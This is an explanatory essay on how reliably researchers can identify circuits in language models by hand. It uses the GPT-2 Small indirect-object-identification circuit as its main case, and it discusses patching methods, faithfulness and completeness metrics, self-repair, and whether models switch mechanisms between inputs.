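# How reliable are circuits identified by hand in language models?

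## How researchers find a circuit by hand

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers record the numbers that pass through a trained model, change some of them, and try to describe the computation in terms a person can follow. They often identify a *circuit*, a subset of the model's components and connections that they claim produces a given behaviour, such as copying a name or completing a range of dates with a later year. Researchers found the best-known circuits in language models by hand between 2021 and 2023. They picked a behaviour, guessed which parts of the model mattered for it, intervened on those parts and revised the guess.

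*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) divides finding a circuit by hand into five steps. The researcher chooses a behaviour and a set of prompts that show it, decides what counts as a part of the model, locates the parts that matter, works out what each one does, and scores the result. In practice, researchers alternate between locating parts and working out what they do, since an idea about what one part does suggests where to look for the next. They make choices at every step, and any of these can lead to a wrong analysis. Following one circuit closely will show how, but this first requires a little background on the models.

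### The model as a graph

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score, called a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token, so the token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next.

Between input and output, the model holds a vector of numbers for each token position, called the *residual stream*. The vector starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds something to it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream at any layer as the initial encoding plus the outputs of all earlier components. Because these contributions are added together, a researcher can examine what a single component contributed.

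Two kinds of component do the adding. An *attention head* moves information between positions. It computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. The better a position's key matches the query, the more weight the head puts on that position's value. Researchers say the head "attends" to the positions it weights heavily. An *MLP block* (short for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information already at a position, working on one position at a time.

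GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. To treat the model as a graph, a researcher takes the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks as nodes and draws an *edge* wherever the output of one can reach another. Since all of them take their input from the same running sum, a head in layer 2 can feed a head in layer 9 directly. A circuit is a subgraph, made up of some of these nodes and edges. Researchers can also divide the model more finely, for instance by counting the same head at two token positions as two nodes, and this choice affects what they find.

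### Activation patching

An *activation* is the output of a component on a particular input. *Activation patching* replaces a component's activation with one from another input and measures how the model's output changes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model, or forward passes:

1. In the clean run the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves the activations.
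2. In the corrupted run the prompt is "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run the prompt is again the one about the Colosseum, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the value from the clean run.

If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris in the third run, the component carries information relevant to the landmark. The usual measure is the *logit difference*, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Suppose the logit for Paris minus the logit for Rome is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. A patch that brings the difference to 0 closes half the gap, an effect of 0.5.

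Patching can only detect what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts here ask where a landmark is, so a component that responds to the answer being a place has the same activation in both runs. Swapping that activation has no effect, even though the component may be essential.

The swap also works in the other direction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the version above *denoising*, which tests whether one clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. *Noising* puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the original was necessary. Their toy example shows that the two can disagree. Suppose components A and B feed a component C. If C needs both, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still corrupted. If either one is enough for C, denoising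 A or B restores the behaviour, but noising just one has no effect because the other is still intact. A researcher who runs only one of these experiments will therefore routinely miss some structures.

*Ablation* is a cruder method related to patching. The researcher removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input. An average is often better than zero because later components may depend on a signal's usual level even when its variation is irrelevant to the task.

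### One case: indirect object identification

The manual study that later work has returned to most often is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 Small on a task called indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. John is the subject, and his name appears twice.

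The researchers wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random places, objects and first names, each one token long. Their metric was the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Over 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, which makes the indirect object about 35 times as likely as the subject. The indirect object had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time. For corrupted input, they kept the templates but used three unrelated names. For example, Alice and Bob might go to the store and Charlie might give the drink. These sentences are still grammatical, but no name repeats and there is no single right answer.

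Ordinary patching was too coarse for what they wanted. A patched head affects everything after it, so the experiment cannot tell whether the head acts on the output directly or through some other head. They introduced *path patching*, which limits the change to the route between a sender and a receiver:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the corrupted one, and save all activations.
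2. Run the original sentence again, with every head frozen at its original activation except the sender, which gets its corrupted value. The MLP blocks recompute as normal.
3. Record what the receiver would now compute.
4. Run the original sentence a last time, give the receiver that recorded value, let everything after it recompute, and note how far the logit difference falls.

A large fall means the route matters. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output and averaged the fall for each route over more than 200 sentence pairs.

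The researchers started with the logits as the receiver and found that only a few heads near the end of the model had a large direct effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero) lowered the logit difference a lot, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. The first three put 0.59 of their attention on Mary on average. To test whether they copied what they attended to, the researchers fed each one the representation of a name, as if its attention had been perfect, and checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in its output. It was more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The researchers called these heads Name Movers. The two heads with the opposite effect passed the same test with the sign reversed, and the researchers called them Negative Name Movers.

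The researchers next looked for what directs the Name Movers' attention to "Mary". Attention depends on the query, so they took the Name Movers' queries as the receiver, and four heads in layers 7 and 8 stood out. When all four were patched, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers therefore called them S-Inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject. These heads mostly attend to the second "John", and further experiments suggested that they pass on both which name it is and where it first occurred. The position signal had the larger effect. Inverting it alone took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so that the model now favoured "John", while randomising only the name signal left the difference at 2.45.

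The researchers then traced back one more step, to the heads that supply this information. Some attend from the second "John" to the first. Others attend to the token just after the first "John", as induction heads do. An induction head continues a repeated sequence. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends to the earlier B and raises its logit. For example, if the text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr D", the head raises the logit of "urs" as the next token. It relies on a second head in an earlier layer, which records at each position what the previous token was.

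The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at each position which token came before |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal that "John" has occurred already, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Supply the same signal by way of the Previous Token heads |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
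| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise her logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the Name Movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues interpreted the circuit as an algorithm that finds all the names so far, drops any that occurs twice, and outputs the remaining one. The Negative Name Movers are not part of these steps. The researchers speculated that these heads help the model hedge, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

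### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Plausible as the story is, it needs a score. *Faithfulness* measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. Let m be the chosen metric, here the average logit difference. In the form that is now common,

F = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m(C) is the score with only the circuit C intact, and m(empty) the score with every component ablated. F is 1 when the circuit does as well as the model and 0 when it does no better than nothing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this formula with average activations as the substitute, and *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) uses it with activations from a counterfactual prompt.

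For the IOI circuit, m(model) is 3.56 and m(C) is 3.10. If the empty circuit, which is the fully ablated model, scores 0, then F = 3.10 / 3.56 = 0.87. If it instead scored 0.50 in favour of the right name, F would be (3.10 − 0.50) / (3.56 − 0.50) = 2.60 / 3.06 = 0.85. Wang and colleagues reported the gap of 0.46 without subtracting a baseline. That gap is 13 percent of the model's score, so they credited the circuit with 87 percent of the model's performance.

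F need not lie between 0 and 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 0.20 for the circuit behind one type of misleading sentence and 3.48 for the circuit behind another. A circuit can score higher than the model if it leaves out components that reduce the model's preference for the right answer. In Wang and colleagues' own figures, for example, their circuit scores 4.07 without the two Negative Name Movers, compared with 3.56 for the model. The score also depends on how the researcher ablates, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found for this same circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*.

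A faithful circuit can still lack important parts. Imagine a model with two identical mechanisms side by side, either of which is enough for the task. A researcher who finds one of them gets a perfect faithfulness score and has described half of what is there. *Completeness* is meant to catch this. It requires that circuit and model stay alike when the same heads are missing from both: for every subset K of the circuit, the difference

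|m(C without K) − m(model without K)|

should be small. In the toy model, let K be the mechanism the researcher found. The circuit is now empty and fails, while the model carries on with its second mechanism, and the difference is large.

The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tried three ways of choosing which K to test. Random subsets and whole classes of heads both gave small differences. The third method, a greedy procedure, built K one head at a time, at each step adding the candidate whose removal changed the circuit's score most. It found differences as large as 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's entire score. These subsets mixed heads from several classes. One, for example, contained two Name Movers, two Induction heads and a Previous Token head. The researchers could not say what the subsets had in common. The circuit is therefore incomplete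 by their own definition, and nobody could tell from the failure what was missing.

They also scored a simpler circuit, with no Negative or Backup Name Movers and fewer of the early heads. Its gap to the model was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, but testing random subsets was enough to show that it was incomplete. Anyone judging by faithfulness alone would therefore have chosen the worse description. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) makes the general point that many different circuits can reach the same faithfulness.

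"Completeness" has a second meaning in the literature. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests it by ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model running. If the circuit is complete, the result should be as bad as ablating everything. This single measurement takes much less compute than a search over subsets, and its scores are not comparable with scores from that search.

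*Minimality* guards against the opposite fault, heads that do not belong. A circuit is minimal if for each of its heads v there is some set K of other heads such that, once K is gone, removing v as well makes a clear difference:

|m(C without K and v) − m(C without K)|

This test requires only one suitable K, which the researcher may search for, so it is much easier to pass than completeness. Every head in the IOI circuit passed, with a difference of at least 1 percent of the model's score, but the margins vary widely. With the other three S-Inhibition heads already removed, removing head 8.10 lowered the circuit's score from 1.01 to 0.24. For two of the backup heads, the score fell only from 0.45 to 0.41. Because the formula uses an absolute value, a head can also pass if removing it raises the score. With the other two Name Movers already removed, removing Name Mover 9.6 raised the circuit's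 score from 1.91 to 2.11.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues added the eight Backup Name Movers after their first draft of the circuit. They had found several copies of each type of head, and to check that they had not missed any, they ablated all three Name Movers at once. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5 percent.

When the researchers repeated the path patching on this damaged model, heads that had barely mattered before now made the largest contributions. One of the Negative Name Movers, 10.7, now contributed towards the correct answer instead of against it. The researchers kept eight heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2 percent, a choice they called arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like Name Movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both, one favours the first "John", and one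 attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit.

This compensation, called *self-repair*, occurs in more than one task. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, saw it in factual recall, where knocking out one attention layer caused another to increase its effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it in the model Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in the later layers showed it, though a small loss usually remained after the repair.

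Two studies from 2026 re-examine the IOI circuit with finer tools. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three Name Movers in their set-up. The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The team also proved that, in an intact model, a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant head can match in activation, in gradient and in the effect of ablating each alone. To tell them apart, they measure every head's effect with the main heads present and again with them removed, then rank heads by how much the effect grows. This method scored 0.94 at picking out the known backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that uses only the intact model scored 0.67. The researcher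 still has to specify the main heads, so a mistake in that choice carries over into the ranking.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backup heads switch on when another component fails. They weakened a signal by degrees instead of deleting it, and measured how much later components contributed. If a head waits for a failure, its contribution should stay flat for a while and then rise. Mostly they found a straight line instead. On IOI, the contributions of seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach rose in a straight line as the signal weakened. On this reading, the heads oppose the signal all along and ablation merely removes that opposition, so "backup" is a poor name for what they normally do. The other three heads did not fit, and most of the study's evidence comes from a true-or-false task in other models, so the matter is probably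 not settled for IOI.

If a researcher ablates a head and sees no change, the result supports only the conclusion that the model does not need that head while all the others are in place. The head may be a backup for another, or another may be compensating for its removal. A small effect is also not good evidence of a small role. The three Name Movers looked almost dispensable when ablated together, even though they are the heads that normally deliver the answer. To show that a component is unnecessary, a researcher would have to remove it in combination with others, and there are too many combinations to test. However, Heimersheim and Nanda note that the remaining components usually make up for only part of the loss, about 70 percent in the Hydra study, so removing an important component still tends to have a visible effect.

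### Where judgement enters

The IOI study is unusually open about its choices, which makes it possible to see what several of them did to the result.

In the prompts used to study "indirect object identification", the right answer is always the name that occurs only once, so a model could do the task by counting names, without knowing anything about indirect objects. Wang and colleagues studied attention heads and left out the MLP blocks, reasoning that only heads move information between positions. Removing the blocks one at a time did little harm, except for the first. But when all the blocks after the first were removed together, the logit difference dropped to −1.1 and the model could no longer do the task. A circuit made only of heads therefore depends on a good deal of computation in the MLP blocks that it does not describe.

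A circuit explains the model's behavior only on the kinds of prompts used to find it. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", both names occurred twice, so the rule about duplicates could no longer determine the answer. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. The researchers had tried this because of what they knew about the circuit, so the result is evidence for it. But the S-Inhibition heads now also attended to the second "Mary". This pattern never occurs in the original templates, and the analysis did not cover it.

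The choice of corrupted input determines which property the researcher traces. For IOI, Heimersheim and Nanda explain that replacing the names while keeping the sentence pattern shows where the model represents the names. Swapping who gives and who receives traces both the name and the position of the indirect object, and reordering the names in the first clause traces the name alone. Zhang and Nanda tested how much the method of corruption matters by searching for the IOI heads again, using plain activation patching and a fixed detection threshold. When they swapped one name for the other and measured probability, they detected one of the three Name Movers and three of the four S-Inhibition heads. When they added random noise to the name instead, they detected no Name Movers and two S-Inhibition heads. None of these searches came close to recovering the full circuit, and Zhang and Nanda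 concluded that finding it had required both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

Their results also depended on the metric. With the name swap, they found both Negative Name Movers using logit difference but only one using probability. However, logit difference compares only two names, so it doesn't measure the model's preference for a name over other words. GPT-2 Small gave the correct name an average probability of 49 percent, so about half of the probability went to other tokens, and the circuit doesn't explain why "Mary" rather than "the" or "his" should come next.

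Researchers also have to decide when to stop, as with the 2 percent threshold for backup heads. Wang and colleagues reported that the exact choice of backups hardly changed the circuit's behaviour. This is reassuring about the circuit's score, but gives less reassurance that the list of heads is right. They also skipped some checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction heads for lack of time.

The names researchers gave to heads may have had the widest influence, because readers remember a name and forget the test behind it. An "induction head" continues a repeated sequence. In the IOI circuit, induction heads supply information about position, but the researchers did not work out how. The "Backup Name Mover" heads include one that favours the subject and another that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Each name summarises a few measurements on particular prompts, and the head may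 not do the same thing on other text.

### Missed and invented transitions

So far the model and the task have stayed fixed, but many of the more interesting claims about circuits are about a model starting to do something new, or doing the same thing in a new way. A *behavioural transition* is a marked change in what a model does over a narrow range of training time, inputs or settings. An *internal transition* is a marked change in the mechanism the model uses, whether or not its behaviour changes. Researchers can miss a real transition of either kind (a *missed transition*), or report one that comes from the metric, the data or the method rather than the model (an *invented transition*).

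Both errors can arise in a comparison across inputs. Suppose a model picks out the repeated name by its position in short sentences and by its identity in long ones. A researcher who averages over a mix of short and long sentences will find both routes, each at moderate strength, and publish them as one circuit. That circuit may be very faithful, but the researcher won't notice that the model switches between the two routes.

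*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows how differences between circuits can wrongly suggest that a model switches mechanisms between inputs. The researchers used a search algorithm to extract 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models, varying how common the tokens in the prompts were. Circuits for rare tokens were larger and contained different edges from circuits for common ones, but further tests suggested that the models used the same mechanism for both. Edges that seemed special to one group of tokens also worked for the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same kind of token also produced different circuits. The researchers call this effect phantom specialisation. In a control experiment with small models that they had trained to follow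 two different rules, the same tests did detect the difference.

To compare a model across training, researchers use *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at particular moments. A model might answer the sums in a test from memory at an early checkpoint and calculate them at a later one. If it gets every sum right both times, researchers looking only at accuracy will miss the change of mechanism.

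A strict metric alone can cause the reverse error, by making steady improvement look like a sudden new ability. Suppose a model is learning to write ten-digit answers, its accuracy on each digit climbs steadily, and errors on different digits are independent. If an answer counts only when all ten digits are right, the score is about 0.1 percent when accuracy per digit is 50 percent, 3 percent when it is 70 percent, and 60 percent when it is 95 percent. A researcher who sees this jump on a graph might well compare the circuits before and after it to find the cause.

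## Switches between mechanisms from one input to another

In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues averaged the effect of each patch over more than 200 sentence pairs and found one circuit for the task. In most later work, researchers likewise collect examples under one label, such as "addition", and look for the circuit that solves them. This assumes that the model solves every example in the same way. If the model switches mechanisms as the input changes, an average over all the examples won't show the switch.

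Algorithms that search for circuits build this assumption into their arithmetic. They rely on an *attribution score*, an estimate of how much patching an edge would change the output. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual procedure. The algorithm computes a score s(e; x) for every edge e on every example x, and then averages over the n examples:

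s(e) = (s(e; x₁) + … + s(e; xₙ)) / n

The procedure keeps the highest-ranked edges until the circuit's faithfulness is high enough, usually at least 80 percent. It includes no check that the examples resemble each other, and it can return only one circuit.

Averaging edge scores across examples can cause a researcher to miss a switch between mechanisms, either by merging two common mechanisms or by hiding a rare one. Suppose a model uses edge A on half of the examples and edge B on the other half. Each scores 1 where the model uses it and 0 elsewhere, while hundreds of irrelevant edges score about 0.1 everywhere. A and B both average 0.5, so both enter the circuit and look like two parts of one mechanism. If the model instead uses B on only one example in twenty, B averages 0.05, which ranks below the irrelevant edges, and it is left out of the circuit.

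### Mixing two tasks on purpose

Rai and colleagues tested the first of these errors by mixing tasks that a model handles differently. They used IOI, addition, the completion of repeated sequences, and *entity binding*. In entity binding, for example, a model told that the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C should answer "medicine" when asked what box D holds. For each pair of tasks, they searched for three circuits, one using 600 examples of the first task, one using 600 of the second, and one using 300 of each. Their main search algorithm was EAP-IG, which estimates attribution scores from gradients, and every circuit kept 5 percent of the model's edges. They scored each circuit on new examples of each task separately.

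For addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion parameters, the faithfulness scores were:

| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, so the model seems to use different mechanisms. The mixed circuit does at least as well as each of them. Of its edges, 28 percent appear in both single-task circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit, 55 percent only in the entity binding circuit, and 2 percent in neither. The search had mostly combined two circuits, which a researcher who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect.

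The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small with IOI and sequence completion. The sequence circuit scored −0.47 on IOI, worse than ablating everything, but the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. The pattern held when the researchers ablated each edge directly instead of estimating its effect. With EAP, a simpler gradient method, seven of the nine pairs they tried showed merging. One exception was addition and entity binding, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding, so it was in effect a circuit for addition alone.

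### Variants of a single task

Nobody would mistake addition and boxes for one task, so the mixtures only prove that merging is possible. To see whether it is a danger in ordinary work, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of the four tasks. The variants they compared differed in one respect, such as the number of people in the sentence, the order of the names, or the use of "Person X" in place of a real name. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. This is a *cross-condition transfer test*. For variants i and j, the shortfall is

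Δ(i→j) = F(circuit for j, tested on j) − F(circuit for i, tested on j)

A transfer counted as failed if the shortfall was larger than a noise floor estimated by repeatedly resampling the test examples. Of 136 pairs in three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither.

These seven pairs are the best evidence that a model switches mechanisms within a task. Four are in IOI, including the change from names to letters in all three models, and three are in entity binding. The evidence for the change from names to letters is convincing in GPT-2 Small, where the shortfalls in the two directions are 27 and 13 points on a 100-point scale and the noise floor is 4. But in three of the seven pairs, the shortfall in one direction exceeds the floor by two points or less. The floor is also calculated with each circuit held fixed, so it leaves out the variation that would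 come from repeating the circuit search on other prompts. The true number of switches could well be smaller than seven.

The 86 one-way pairs are harder to interpret. The mechanism for one variant may include the mechanism for the other, the two may partly overlap, or the search may have worked poorly on one of the variants. An example from entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows how hard these explanations are to tell apart. Each prompt lists eight boxes, and the variants differ in which box the prompt asks about.

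| Box asked about | Circuit for box 1 | Circuit for box 8 | That box's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

In their text, Rai and colleagues write that the circuit for the first box falls from 0.93 on the first box to 0.27 on the eighth. Their full results show that this circuit scores 0.80 on the first box, and that 0.93 is the score of the eighth box's circuit on the eighth box. The difference of 0.66 is therefore between two circuits on the same prompts, those for the eighth box.

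A gradual change in mechanism, with something extra for the last box, fits the scores better than a clean switch. The overlap between the circuits' edges falls steadily with distance, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring boxes to 0.41 for the first and the eighth, which suggests a gradual change. The score of the box 1 circuit drops by only 0.12 between the first box and the seventh, then by 0.41 from the seventh to the eighth, which looks like a switch. However, if the model had exchanged one mechanism for another, the box 8 circuit should fail on box 1, but it does better there than box 1's own circuit.

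In these prompts the eighth box is always the last, so they cannot separate the effect of a long list from the effect of being at the end. Asking about the eighth of twelve boxes would help separate the two. The scores are also averages over 200 prompts, so a score of 0.68 could mean that the circuit works slightly less well on every prompt, or that it works fully on most and fails on the rest. Only the second would be a switch between mechanisms. Plotting the score for each prompt would show which is happening.

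### Different circuits for one mechanism

The frequency study by Makou and colleagues is the main warning against the opposite error, reporting a switch that the model does not make. In their copying task, the model sees five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and the first five again, and should then continue with the target. The rule is the same whichever words the prompt contains. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth set sampled words according to their frequency in the training text. For each of these five conditions, they built three fresh datasets and found a circuit for each dataset in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, giving 75 circuits. They used ACDC, an algorithm that tests edges one at a time and deletes those whose removal barely changes the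 output.

At first the circuits looked specialised by word frequency. In every model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable. In the largest model, overlap was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them, measured as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits for rarer words in that model also reached 92 percent accuracy on more common words, while circuits for more common words reached 72 percent on rarer ones. These results alone could have led a researcher to conclude that the model treats rare words differently.

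Makou and colleagues then asked what the extra edges do. They started from a strict core of edges that appear under all five conditions, added the edges specific to one band, and measured how much the accuracy rose:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the band's own words

A value of 1 means the edges help equally on every band, and a value near 0 means they are specialised to their own. Values for the models ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. In the largest model, the edges added 0.756 to accuracy on their own band and 0.733 on the others.

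The strict core alone retained 71 percent of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14 percent in the largest. A looser core, made of edges that appear under at least three of the five conditions, recovered at least 99 percent in all but the smallest model. According to the researchers, the model has several routes that can do the same work, and small differences between prompts affect which of them ACDC deletes.

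They also repeated the main comparisons on subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose "is" or "are". Edges again transferred well, with efficiencies of 0.94 to 0.99. However, the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and in most models the uneven transfer reversed direction. Those two patterns seem specific to the copying task, and are weak evidence of how models handle rare words in general.

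### Could the tests have missed a real switch?

A negative result like this is informative only if the tests can detect a switch when there is one. To check this, Makou and colleagues ran a control experiment with ten small transformers that they trained. The first token of the prompt determined which of two rules the model had to follow. Under one rule it had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, and under the other it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLP blocks did the reverse. So before searching for any circuits, the researchers knew that these six models used two mechanisms.

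The tests gave a very different result on these models. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06, so edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This is good evidence that the tests can find a large switch. It is weaker evidence that they can find small ones, because copying with attention and recalling with MLP blocks are about as different as two mechanisms in a transformer can be.

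The copying experiment also had limited statistical power. An advantage for a band's own words had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model, to have an 80 percent chance of being detected. All five models showed a significant advantage, of 1.6 to 2.9 points. Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to their ablation method, which substitutes values from corrupted prompts, because it was no longer significant when they substituted zeros or averages.

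This argument is weaker than it looks because, with zeros, the three largest models could hardly do the task, which left little room for a difference. With averages, the advantage in those models grew to between 5 and 7 points, but the results varied too much for it to be significant. Frequency could therefore still have a small effect, though a complete switch of mechanism looks very unlikely.

The researchers did find one internal difference. When they read off the model's prediction after each layer, it settled later for rare words (at 78 to 90 percent of the model's depth) than for common words (61 to 72 percent). They don't know why. ACDC keeps or deletes an edge at all token positions at once, so the circuits could not have shown whether the model uses the same edges at different positions for different inputs.

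### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

How researchers score a circuit affects whether they can detect switches between mechanisms. Suppose head A sends its output to B, C and D, and the circuit contains only the edge from A to B. *Edge-level evaluation* keeps that edge intact and gives C and D a corrupted version of A's output. *Source-level evaluation* keeps A's output intact on all three edges, including the two outside the circuit.

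Makou and colleagues scored the strict core both ways. Source-level accuracy was 22 percentage points higher in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest, where the same edges scored about 97 percent at source level and about 12 percent by the stricter method. Most published circuits have source-level scores. The 87 percent for the IOI circuit is one example, since Wang and colleagues ablated whole heads and let the remaining heads send their output anywhere.

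A transfer test can detect a switch between mechanisms only if the circuit can fail on the new input. If an incomplete circuit scores 97 percent because of edges outside it, it will probably score well on other inputs too, and the researcher will conclude that the mechanism is the same. Makou and colleagues recommend edge-level scores as the main measure, with source-level scores as an upper bound.

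### What overlap and transfer can each show

The two studies used different models, tasks and search algorithms, so their figures are not directly comparable, but each reveals a weakness in the other's evidence.

The overlap between two circuits is hard to interpret without knowing how much two searches agree when nothing has changed. Among Rai and colleagues' pairs, the median overlap was 0.45 where transfer failed in both directions and 0.54 where it succeeded in both. In Makou and colleagues' largest model, repeated searches on the same kind of word had an overlap of only 0.385. Circuits that probably reflect different mechanisms in one study therefore overlap more than circuits for a single mechanism in the other. Rai and colleagues provide a baseline of 0.58, from circuits for two halves of the same variant, and 0.45 is a modest drop from that.

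Transfer is more informative because it measures what a circuit does. When transfer fails in both directions, it is reasonable to conclude that the model uses two mechanisms, provided that each circuit works well on its own examples and neither variant is too hard for the model. Failure in only one direction is much weaker evidence, because the copying circuits also transferred better one way than the other, even though their mechanism seems to have been the same.

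A circuit that transfers to other inputs may also combine several mechanisms. The circuit that Rai and colleagues found on a mixture of addition and entity binding works on both tasks, and it contains two mechanisms. The same could happen within the copying task if a model copied nouns in one way and verbs in another. Every frequency band contains both nouns and verbs, so the circuit found on each band would include both mechanisms and transfer to the other bands. Makou and colleagues' results are evidence against a switch that depends on word frequency, but they can't rule out one that depends on some other property of the prompt.

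In a more direct test, Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the final position with the one from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the replacement at least 94 percent of the time, and swaps within a band gave almost the same result. This confirms that the model represents its answer in the same form for rare and common words. But the swaps worked best in late layers, where the model has already mostly found the answer, and two different mechanisms that deliver the answer in the same form would produce the same result.

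### Two name orders in IOI

GPT-2 Small may switch mechanisms within the IOI task, depending on the order of the names. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is the first name in the sentence. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", it is the second. Researchers call these orders ABBA and BABA and usually pool them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), for example, defines the task as an equal mix of the two. GPT-2 Small gets about 99 percent right in either order, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it treats them differently.

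Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoided averaging by tracing a separate circuit for every prompt. Their method, ACC++, looks for the reason that a head attends from one token to another. Before the softmax, the attention score is

score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

where x_d and x_s are the residual stream vectors at the two positions and Ω combines the head's query and key weights. A standard decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions, so that the score becomes a sum of separate terms. A *signal* is what one earlier component writes along one of these directions. The researchers rank the signals by their estimated effect and remove them one by one until the attention falls below a threshold. The signals they had to remove become edges in the circuit, and they repeat the procedure for the heads that sent them.

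The circuits were then grouped by how many signals they shared. In GPT-2 Small, the prompts divided cleanly into ABBA and BABA, and the wording of the sentence made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed more groups, which were small and followed the wording. A finding about which inputs cause a switch in one model may therefore not hold for another.

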